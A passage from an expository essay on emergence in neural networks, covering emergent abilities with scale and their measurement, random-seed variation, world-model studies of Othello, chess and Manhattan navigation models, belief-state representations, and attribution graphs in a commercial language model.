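A sceptic could say that none of this order is spontaneous, because the designers chose a goal and every update moves the weights towards it. Krakauer and colleagues raise a related concern by distinguishing two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple, nearly identical parts, such as molecules, follow simple rules and produce complex structure. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in structure from a complex environment. They place language models in this second group, with organisms, brains and economies.

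Learning adjusts each part of a knowledge-in system individually, so the system's order doesn't arise spontaneously as a crystal's does. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had programmed it in. In the extreme case, a model would represent every detail of its environment separately and compress nothing.

The modular-addition network was close to this extreme after it had memorised its training pairs. Rotation differs because the network compressed what it learned from the data, a real regularity in the addition table, into five frequencies. Krakauer and colleagues count the discovery of a new basis, a small set of functions that can encode the regularities in a large dataset, as one possible sign of emergence. As a candidate in language models, they cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which loss fell sharply at the same time as an internal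 structure for grammar appeared.

The sceptic's argument would also apply to evolved systems. Krakauer and colleagues' own examples of knowledge-in emergence include bird flocks and insects that coordinate through chemical trails. Natural selection shaped the rules each animal follows, presumably in part because of what groups achieve by following them. Few people would deny that the flocks and trails are emergent. If selection for a result doesn't rule out self-organisation in these animals, training a network for a result shouldn't either.

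But the comparison isn't perfect, because nothing directs the ants while they form a trail, even though evolution shaped their rules over many generations. In a training run, by contrast, the program calculates a separate correction for every weight at every step, all from the same loss.

The corrections are only partly centralised. The program controls the order of the calculations and applies all the updates together, but the correction to each weight depends on signals from nearby neurons. These are the activity of the neuron that sends through the weight and an error signal at the neuron that receives, which comes from neurons in the next layer. The loss also doesn't specify how the network should make its predictions. In modular addition, memorising and rotating both gave almost perfect results on the training pairs.

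A training run meets all five conditions for complexity and shows at least one of its products, self-organisation, if the disorder condition requires only some randomness and no plan for the final arrangement. If the condition also excludes any central coordination, a training run fails it. The first reading seems more reasonable, because Wiesner and Ladyman define disorder as a lack of correlation between parts and say that complex systems are never completely disordered. A run that starts from random weights and learns from random batches has disorder in this sense.

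### Are the trained weights a honeycomb?

Wiesner and Ladyman hold that complex systems are always dynamic but often produce static order. A hive's division of labour lasts only while the bees keep working, but the honeycomb they build keeps its shape after they have gone.

Trained weights resemble the honeycomb. They stop changing when training ends, they need no energy to persist, and anyone with the file can copy them.

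But bees make honeycomb out of wax, whereas the weights were themselves parts of the training run. A saved model is more like a hive whose bees have frozen mid-work, with their division of labour still visible. In the modular-addition network, for example, 44 neurons work mainly with the frequency k = 14, and other groups work with the other four frequencies. This division formed during training through the neurons' effects on one another's updates, but nothing maintains or adjusts it in the saved file.

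The weights are like part of a hive during training, when they affect one another's updates, and more like the honeycomb afterwards, when they stay fixed. Developers can reverse this change by loading the saved weights and resuming training.

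## Three-digit addition and the abilities that appear with scale

Grokking and the formation of induction heads happen partway through a single training run. Most discussions of emergence in language models instead compare finished models of different sizes. The usual example is adding two three-digit numbers. According to figures that Krakauer and colleagues quote, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

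Results like this surprised researchers because a model's loss, its average penalty for predicting text badly, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, training text and computation. The curves it follows are known as scaling laws. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which scores improved much less smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance, a change they described as a phase transition.

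Researchers found dozens of abilities that appear with scale. Several came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, also did no better than guessing when judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the design was at fault, but PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters, beat guessing without the design change they had suggested.

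### A steep score from a steady improvement

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. If an answer has four tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴.

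| Probability that each token is right | Probability that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.4 |

The model improves steadily at single tokens, but its score on whole answers rises fivefold.

Running the same calculation backwards from the three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% gives values for p of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. Going from 6 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a doubling, would have added about 0.2 to p, while going from 13 to 175 billion, nearly four doublings, would have added about 0.4. By this measure, the models improved more slowly per doubling after 13 billion parameters. These numbers are rough, since errors in different digits aren't independent and a token may contain several digits. The figures also include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters,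 so they can't show whether the score rose suddenly or gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues generalize this by assuming that the loss per token follows a scaling law, L = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of a correct token is then e^(−L), and the probability of getting all k tokens of an answer right is e^(−kL). On the usual graph, with N on a logarithmic scale, a longer answer delays the rise without making it steeper. The score can therefore stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climb, even though L falls smoothly.

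They tested this explanation on GPT-3 and related models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, and found that the models improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will probably get none of 100 questions right and so look incapable. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

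In BIG-Bench, two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified by hand. One was exact match, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. With two options, increasing the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so the same change only reduces the error from 0.52 to 0.48. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to LaMDA, another Google model, the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately gave image-processing networks an all-or-nothing score, which produced apparent jumps in abilities that nobody had thought emergent.

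### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models became better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. They warned that scoring by exact match could make gradual improvement look like emergence. But they considered the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appeared on many classification tasks, such as the multiple-choice questions in MMLU.

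Partial credit can also give very different errors the same score. If the right answer is 1,234, both 1,235 and 8,234 have one wrong digit, though one is out by 1 and the other by 7,000. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, raises this objection to token edit distance. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on word unscrambling, token edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to whether the whole answer was right. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, since a model that can almost do a task may be little more useful than one that can't do it at all. Researchers also devised the smoother measures after they had seen the jumps, and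 choosing the right measure in advance is harder.

The best evidence for a real threshold comes from plotting scores against training loss instead of size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and school mathematics in both languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually.

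Du and colleagues also measured the Brier score and the probability given to the right option on the two exams, and the threshold remained. The Brier score had already improved somewhat before the threshold, but that needn't mean the models had become better at answering the questions. A model that always gives one of four options all the probability, and is right a quarter of the time, has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it gives each option a probability of 0.25 instead, its score falls to 0.75, although it is still only guessing. A smooth Brier curve, including LaMDA's, could therefore hide a threshold in a model's ability to answer the questions. Still, the threshold Du and colleagues found was a bend in the curve rather than a leap, and it appeared only on some tasks.

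*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation. Many of the tests put a few solved examples in the prompt, and larger models are better at using them. Models trained to follow instructions also do better when the prompt explains the task. Many apparently separate abilities would then come from one or two general ones that improve predictably with size. This would leave fewer things to explain, but it wouldn't remove emergence altogether. Models' use of earlier text improved suddenly when induction heads formed, so in-context learning may itself start abruptly during training.

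### Same size, different outcome

Most scaling curves plot only one model at each size, which hides the effect of chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that got most sums right and one that failed almost completely. The share of successful models rose with size, mostly gradually.

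Suppose 10% of models succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the largest. A developer who trains one model at each size will usually see the smallest fail and the largest succeed, with an apparent jump somewhere between them. A different random seed could move the jump to another size.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the largest loss on any token in an answer, which changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. They still found two clusters, so the clusters were not an artefact of exact-match scoring. Success also required a minimum model size. One-layer models never learned to handle the longer sums, however wide they were, and the successful cluster appeared abruptly at three layers, though most models succeeded only at larger sizes.

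Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced their final attention layer and output weights with random numbers, and retrained them with 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, the smaller models split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it couldn't produce answers in the multiple-choice format, and the other at least matched random guessing. All the larger models learned the format. This extends the result to real language models, though for a modest skill that the original models already had.

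Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models when an ability appeared. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did. When a model learned the task, the probability it assigned to the right answer rose abruptly. The timing of this rise varied from seed to seed, but it came earlier on average in larger models.

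Baherwani and colleagues then copied attention patterns from the first saved version that could do the task into the version saved just before it. Changing 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement. This is much better evidence of reorganisation than a jump in a score, because it identifies what changed and shows that the change mattered. However, the evidence comes from simple tasks, and mostly from single examples.

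Looking inside a model can also make a jump in ability less surprising. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. Their ability to copy repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. As an early sign, Howe tracked the heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads rely on. When these heads passed a set strength, the copying ability usually followed about 975 steps later. Forecasts based on this sign were correct to within about 150 steps for all 15 models held back for testing. A similar warning based on the training loss came only about 50 steps ahead.

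The method depends on knowing the mechanism. Howe built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for a reason other than copying, and the warning went off in all ten runs where copying could not develop. Combining the warning with an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms. Nobody has such a detailed account of the mechanisms behind most abilities of large models.

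Forecasts from scores alone are still unreliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that choosing the measure carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it. Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right that scoring can create a jump, but scoring doesn't create every jump.

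### Five conditions for emergence

Even a real jump might not be emergence in the sense complexity scientists use. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say the term usually applies when a system meets at least some of them.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation, which has a simpler description |
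| Criticality | The organisation changes abruptly as a control variable changes, and the new organisation has a new description |
| Compression | The system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently |
| Novel bases | The system discovers a small set of building blocks that encode regularities |
| Generalisation | What the system learned on one task helps it with different tasks |

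A plot of scores against model size can show an abrupt change, and perhaps generalisation if the test questions really differ from the training text. It can't show a new organisation or a compressed representation, because those are inside the network.

Krakauer and colleagues conclude that a jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. It isn't necessary because a few bulk variables can describe a fluid that undergoes no sudden change. It isn't sufficient because a computer program may fail until a programmer adds the last loop, and then work perfectly. Similarly, the accuracy of a microprocessor's adder on eight-bit sums could rise sharply when the last gates are installed, even though engineers planned every gate.

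They also reject double descent as evidence. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network gets larger, but simple regression models can show the same pattern. They are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images. The peak in that network's error coincided with a change in the statistical structure of its weights. Krakauer and colleagues count this as an emergent capability because the improvement came with a new form of internal representation.

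### Why scale is not like temperature

*Emergence* (2025), a review covering physics, biology, sociology and computer science, treats the phase transition in language models as more than a metaphor and credits Wei and colleagues with making it rigorous. That seems too generous, because their definition requires only a difference between smaller and larger models, while a phase transition in physics involves much more.

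When a magnet cools through its critical temperature, its atoms begin to align. Temperature is the control variable, which the experimenter changes. The strength of the overall magnetisation is the order parameter, which measures how much the atoms have aligned. Near the transition, magnetisation follows a power law in the distance from the critical temperature. The two phases also have different symmetries, because the hot magnet has no preferred direction and the cold one does.

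A benchmark score is a poor order parameter because it measures success at a task, and two models can reach the same score by different methods, including memorising similar examples. Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that language models have distinct phases. Zhao and colleagues' two clusters are perhaps the closest thing to phases, but they are groups of separately trained models.

The control variable is a bigger problem. A scaling graph's horizontal axis shows a single quantity, such as parameters or computation, but Krakauer and colleagues point out that "scale" stands for something with very many dimensions. It may mean billions of interdependent weights, a huge body of text whose words depend on one another, or both. A model can learn very different things from two training sets with the same number of tokens.

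Having several control variables doesn't rule out a phase transition. The temperature at which water boils depends on pressure, so physicists hold the pressure fixed or map both variables. Du and colleagues did something similar when they kept the text, the tokens and the network's design the same, and found that loss predicted scores better than size did. But loss is a result of training, so engineers can't set it directly.

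Small experiments can come closer to physics. Baherwani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on strings of random bits, where each bit of the answer depended on a fixed selection of the input bits. They could vary the string length and the number of relevant bits separately. The networks learned when very few or nearly all of the bits mattered. For intermediate numbers, learning became harder as the strings grew, and at 32 bits the networks made no progress. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right bits in a 16-bit version, the networks learned smoothly and almost at once. These results suggest a boundary between tasks a given network can and cannot learn with a given amount of training, though not necessarily a phase transition in the strict sense.

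Comparisons between companies' models lack this control. On MMLU, Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with only 13 billion parameters and less computation. Du and colleagues attribute this to more and better-filtered training text. Similarly, on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance, while GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and a different way of splitting numbers into tokens may have helped, but say that testing every difference would have cost too much.

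The same problem applies to newer commercial models. A company may change the size, the data, the later stages of training and the software around the model between releases, often without publishing the details. Results also depend on the prompt, and CSET notes that asking a model to work step by step can greatly improve its mathematics without further training. A large rise on a benchmark from one version to the next may be a real advance, but it doesn't show that the model crossed a threshold of scale.

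### Every learned ability, or only some

CSET also uses a broader meaning of emergence, which it distinguishes from the sudden appearance of abilities with scale. It counts every ability a neural network learns as emergent, because nobody designs those abilities. Three-digit addition would be emergent in this sense even if scores had risen in a straight line.

This captures an important difference from the 6502, whose engineers designed its method of addition, but it can't distinguish one learned ability from another. By this standard, a network that stored every three-digit sum as a separate fact would have an emergent ability, and so would one that had learned to carry digits. Krakauer and colleagues would count only the second as a serious candidate, because the first compresses nothing. Their definition is more useful for studying complexity but harder to apply, because researchers have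 to find the method the network uses.

The broader definition concerns where an ability came from, and a scaling curve provides no evidence about that. The curve is also poor evidence of how a model's parts work together. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that larger models perform better, but that there is no evidence that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. His experiments compared whole models with one another, so they didn't test for this kind of interaction between parts. An ant colony's rate of food gathering might rise smoothly with the number of ants even though the ants coordinate through their trails.

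Wiesner and Ladyman's test also applies to one system at a time, whereas each point on a scaling curve is the score of a separately trained model. The curve can't show whether any of those models has feedback, disorder or self-organisation. It is most useful for choosing which models to examine internally. If two models differ only in size or random seed and only one can add, comparing their internal workings may reveal whether that model has organised itself differently or has only stored more sums.

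## A model trained on Othello moves and the board it represents

In the strictest sense, emergence requires a few summary variables that predict what a network does next. If the network uses those variables, changing them should change its behaviour in the expected way. The best-known candidate is a representation of the Othello board inside a small transformer trained only on lists of moves.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and one move can change many of those colours.

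In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token, so a game became a sequence of at most 60 tokens. The other four squares, in the centre of the board, already hold discs at the start. Nothing in the input indicated that the tokens stood for squares, that C4 is next to B4, or that the discs had two colours. The network had eight layers and used a vector of 512 numbers for each move.

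After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

### Reading the board from the activations

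Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether the network represented the board. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict whether each square is black, white or empty from the network's internal vector after a given move, while the network's weights stay fixed. A powerful probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves, so the researchers also trained probes on a network with random weights.

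A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer of the trained network, but about 26% in the random network. Linear probes, which only multiply the vector by a matrix before choosing a colour, misclassified more than 20% even in the trained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong property, each disc's colour. Linear probes trained to predict whether each disc belonged to the current player or to the opponent were up to 99.6% accurate. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and whether that player is black. Neither fact alone determines the colour, as with the two bits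 in the example of synergy, and a linear probe can't combine them.

The model represented the board, but the representation looked tangled to researchers who described it in terms of black and white. When any search for summary variables fails, it may only be because the researchers chose the wrong ones.

### Changing the represented board

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the represented board during the computation. They took a partial game with board B and chose a board B′ that differed from it by one disc. They then changed the internal vector x in small steps until the probe read B′ from it:

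x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α is the step size. One edit wasn't enough, because later layers also draw on vectors that still reflect the old board. The researchers let the network compute the next layer, edited the result again, and continued in this way to the last layer.

If the network uses the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on B′. For example, when B′ had ten legal moves, Li and colleagues compared them with the network's ten most probable moves and counted each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error. They also tried boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the vector in each layer.

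| Edit to the represented board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

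Krakauer and colleagues consider the Othello network a possible example of emergence through compression, one of their five conditions. But they write that there is only weak evidence that the representation causes the network to predict legal moves, and they call the overall evidence for emergent world models incomplete. "Weak" is hard to reconcile with these experiments, because every kind of edit removed at least 95% of the errors, and editing worked on boards unlike any in the training data.

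The edits don't show that the network relies on the board alone. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the complete board first appeared with the layer where the correct set of legal moves first appeared. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, increasingly often as the game went on. Late in a game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may have shortcuts that don't need the whole board. But editing the board late in the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task, or that it makes a rough prediction early and uses the board to correct it.

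### Many local rules

A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. An eight-layer network can't perform 60 such updates one after another, so it has to work out the board another way. Krakauer and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 (a pseudonym) and colleagues, which found that the network's internal model amounted to a large "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules that each concern a small part of the board. One rule might be that if a player has just moved to C4, with an opponent's disc on D4 and the player's own on E4, then the disc on D4 now belongs to that player.

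This is a serious objection to the claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello in a compact form. A programmer could write a rule for trapping discs in a few lines that applies to every square and direction. A collection of local rules has to cover each case separately and may miss some.

The possibility that the board is produced by complicated machinery is a weaker objection to the claim that the board is a good coarse-graining. The temperature of a gas is a useful summary even though it results from an enormous number of separate collisions. Similarly, the represented board can be compact even if the machinery that produces it is not. The claim depends on whether the board is enough to predict the network's next moves, or whether the moves that led to it still make a difference.

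### Two routes to the same state

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the compression test, which comes close to answering this. The test takes two different sequences of moves that lead to the same board and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%. If the model accepts a continuation after one sequence and rejects it after the other, its predictions depend on the earlier moves as well as the current board.

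A model could pass the first test by treating all boards alike, so a second test uses pairs of different boards. Some continuations distinguish the two boards because they are legal from only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing the boards, and precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct. Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to Li and colleagues' networks and to their own transformers, which were trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. In the taxi data, the state is the current intersection and the destination.

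| Training data | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The network from the intervention experiments passes this paper's test almost perfectly, although critics of the Othello result often cite the paper. A second network, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 110,000 championship games, fails. The test may be somewhat unfair to this network, because it learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones, and a legal but weak move could easily fall just below the 1% threshold after one sequence and just above it after the other. But the network also failed a more practical test. Vafa and colleagues had each network play out games and sometimes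 replaced its chosen move with a random legal one. When they replaced 10% of the moves, the championship network completed only 5% of its games without an illegal move, while the network trained on random games completed 97%.

The Manhattan models scored very well on ordinary measures. Nearly all the turns they predicted were possible, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, but when random detours replaced 10% of its turns, only 8% of its routes were valid. For the model trained on random routes, 97% of routes were valid even when detours replaced half the turns.

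Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's directions. Even the map from the model trained on random routes contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct directions, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. A readable state is not enough, because the Manhattan models had one and still treated different routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

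### Orbits without gravity, and illegal chess moves

A model might represent a state well enough for its original task but not use it to learn anything new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

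The transformer could extend the pattern of an orbit, but it seemed not to have learned what causes it. Its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly.

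Othello models did poorly on a similar test. Vafa and colleagues randomly assigned each board a 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for two games that had reached the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no previous training scored 0.71. When they trained models to draw the whole board, the drawings often had errors but still implied the right set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these models often recover "enough of" the board to calculate the next move.

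This doesn't contradict the interventions, which tested how a network chooses its moves, not how it learns a new task. The board explains the network's play very well but poorly predicts how such a network would adapt to a different question about Othello.

Results for chess are less encouraging, even for legal play. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on random games or on games by people and chess programs. The models with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then tested the models against an opponent that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. This opponent succeeded in 97% of games against a model trained in the usual way on 10 million random games. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 38% of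 games from familiar openings and 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

The represented board also seemed to have little to do with these mistakes. When models with the most training data made an illegal move under an attack aimed at the probe, the move was usually also illegal on the board that the probe read from the activations, so the prediction went against information the model already contained. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which changes to the last layer's vector would improve the probe's reading and which would improve the move. These changes were almost at right angles, so correcting the reading would barely affect the move, and vice versa.

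They conclude that the board has no causal role in most of their models, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. They looked only at the last layer, whereas the successful Othello edits began in the middle layers. By the last layer, a network may already have used the board and begun to discard it. In Li and colleagues' network, the probe's error rose from 1.7% at the seventh layer to 4.6% at the eighth. Editing the middle layers of a chess model would be a better test. The illegal moves are still good evidence that these models don't apply the rules reliably, whether or not they represent the board.

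### Beliefs about a hidden state

An Othello board follows exactly from the moves. In many other processes, the observer can only estimate the hidden state. Suppose a machine is in state A or state B and prints a 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. After each symbol, it switches state with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with no idea which state it is in and sees a 1 should now give A a probability of 0.9. Allowing for a possible switch, the probability that the machine is in A for the next symbol is

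0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

A second 1 would raise this to about 0.78, and a 0 would lower it to about 0.34. This probability is the observer's belief state. The observer needs to keep nothing else from the past, because histories that lead to the same belief also lead to the same predictions.

With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so two numbers can describe it and each belief is a point in a triangle. For one such process, Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a transformer that learned to predict the symbols from Mess3. A linear projection of its last layer's vectors onto two dimensions closely matched the predicted fractal.

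The result is impressive because theory had specified the pattern before anyone looked for it, and a fractal is unlikely to appear by accident. Two numbers summarise everything about the past that matters for prediction. Unlike the Othello edits, though, reading the activations doesn't by itself show that the network uses these numbers to choose its output.

The same idea underlies a measure called statistical complexity. The physicist James Crutchfield groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions about the future and calls each group a causal state. The statistical complexity of a process, C, is the Shannon entropy of its causal states, measured in bits. No history helps to predict the next toss of a fair coin, so the coin has only one causal state and C is 0. Unlike ordinary entropy, C is zero for any purely random process of this kind. The sequence 010101… has two causal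 states, depending on which digit came last. Each has a probability of one half, so C is 1 bit.

For a process like Mess3, different beliefs are different causal states. There are infinitely many of them, so the statistical complexity can be infinite even though the process has only three hidden states. But statistical complexity measures the process that produces the data, not the network that predicts it. A transformer that represents the right beliefs has captured the structure of a complex process, which doesn't make the transformer itself a complex system.

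### Summary variables in full-size models

With the board and the hidden process, researchers knew which states to look for. Nobody has a list of the states that ordinary text depends on, so the same tests are difficult to apply to a full-size language model. Vafa and colleagues applied them to GPT-4 in 2024, using puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21 because it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that left the same arrangements possible. This result may not hold for GPT-4's successors.

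Researchers can also look for the variables directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They replaced parts of the network with an approximation made of features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They drew attribution graphs to trace how the active features influence one another and the next token. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Dallas features activated Texas features, which made "Austin" a more likely answer. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

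This is the same kind of evidence as the Othello edits, because the researchers changed an intermediate variable and the output changed as expected. But the graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Krakauer and colleagues quote the researchers' remark that a faithful description apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". They compare such mechanisms to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an overly complicated way.

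Attribution graphs therefore don't yet amount to a coarse-grained theory of a language model. Each graph explains one answer to one prompt, whereas the variables that describe a fluid apply to any of its flows. Such a theory would need to use a limited set of variables to explain the model's answers to many different prompts and predict its answers to new ones. The graphs may still supply some of these variables, since a feature such as the one for Texas can presumably contribute to many answers.

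### How accurate a summary has to be

The percentage of correct next-token predictions can't establish whether a summary is good enough. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh represents nothing about the game, but its predictions are legal whenever no column is full. With 1,000 rows, they are legal in more than 99% of positions. Similarly, the orbit model's R² of 0.9999 didn't show whether it had learned the law of gravity.

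A better standard, and the usual one for coarse-graining, is that the summary should predict the network's output about as well as the full activations do. The comparison should give extra weight to cases where different states lead to different outcomes, since easy predictions can otherwise hide the failures. It should also include unfamiliar inputs, like the detours and the unreachable boards, and edits to the summary itself. The acceptable error depends on the purpose, as it does when an engineer treats water as a continuous fluid.

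By this standard, the board is a good summary of how the Othello network trained on random games predicts legal moves. A microprocessor's registers would also meet the standard, but engineers specified them. Li and colleagues supplied only moves, and the network came to represent a board during training. That makes the board a strong example of emergence in the coarse-grained sense, though in a network that only predicts Othello moves. No summary of a full-size language model has passed a comparable test across everything the model can do.

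## A model writing text from its own earlier output

In training, a language model reads text from other sources. When it generates text, more and more of its input is its own output. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes this loop as

yₙ₊₁ ~ softmax(z(sₙ)/T)
sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁)

where sₙ is the text after n tokens, z(sₙ) is the network's list of scores, T is the temperature, and "~" means that the sampler draws the token at random with these probabilities. The state is the whole text so far. It contains everything needed to work out the probabilities for the next token, which makes the loop a Markov chain.

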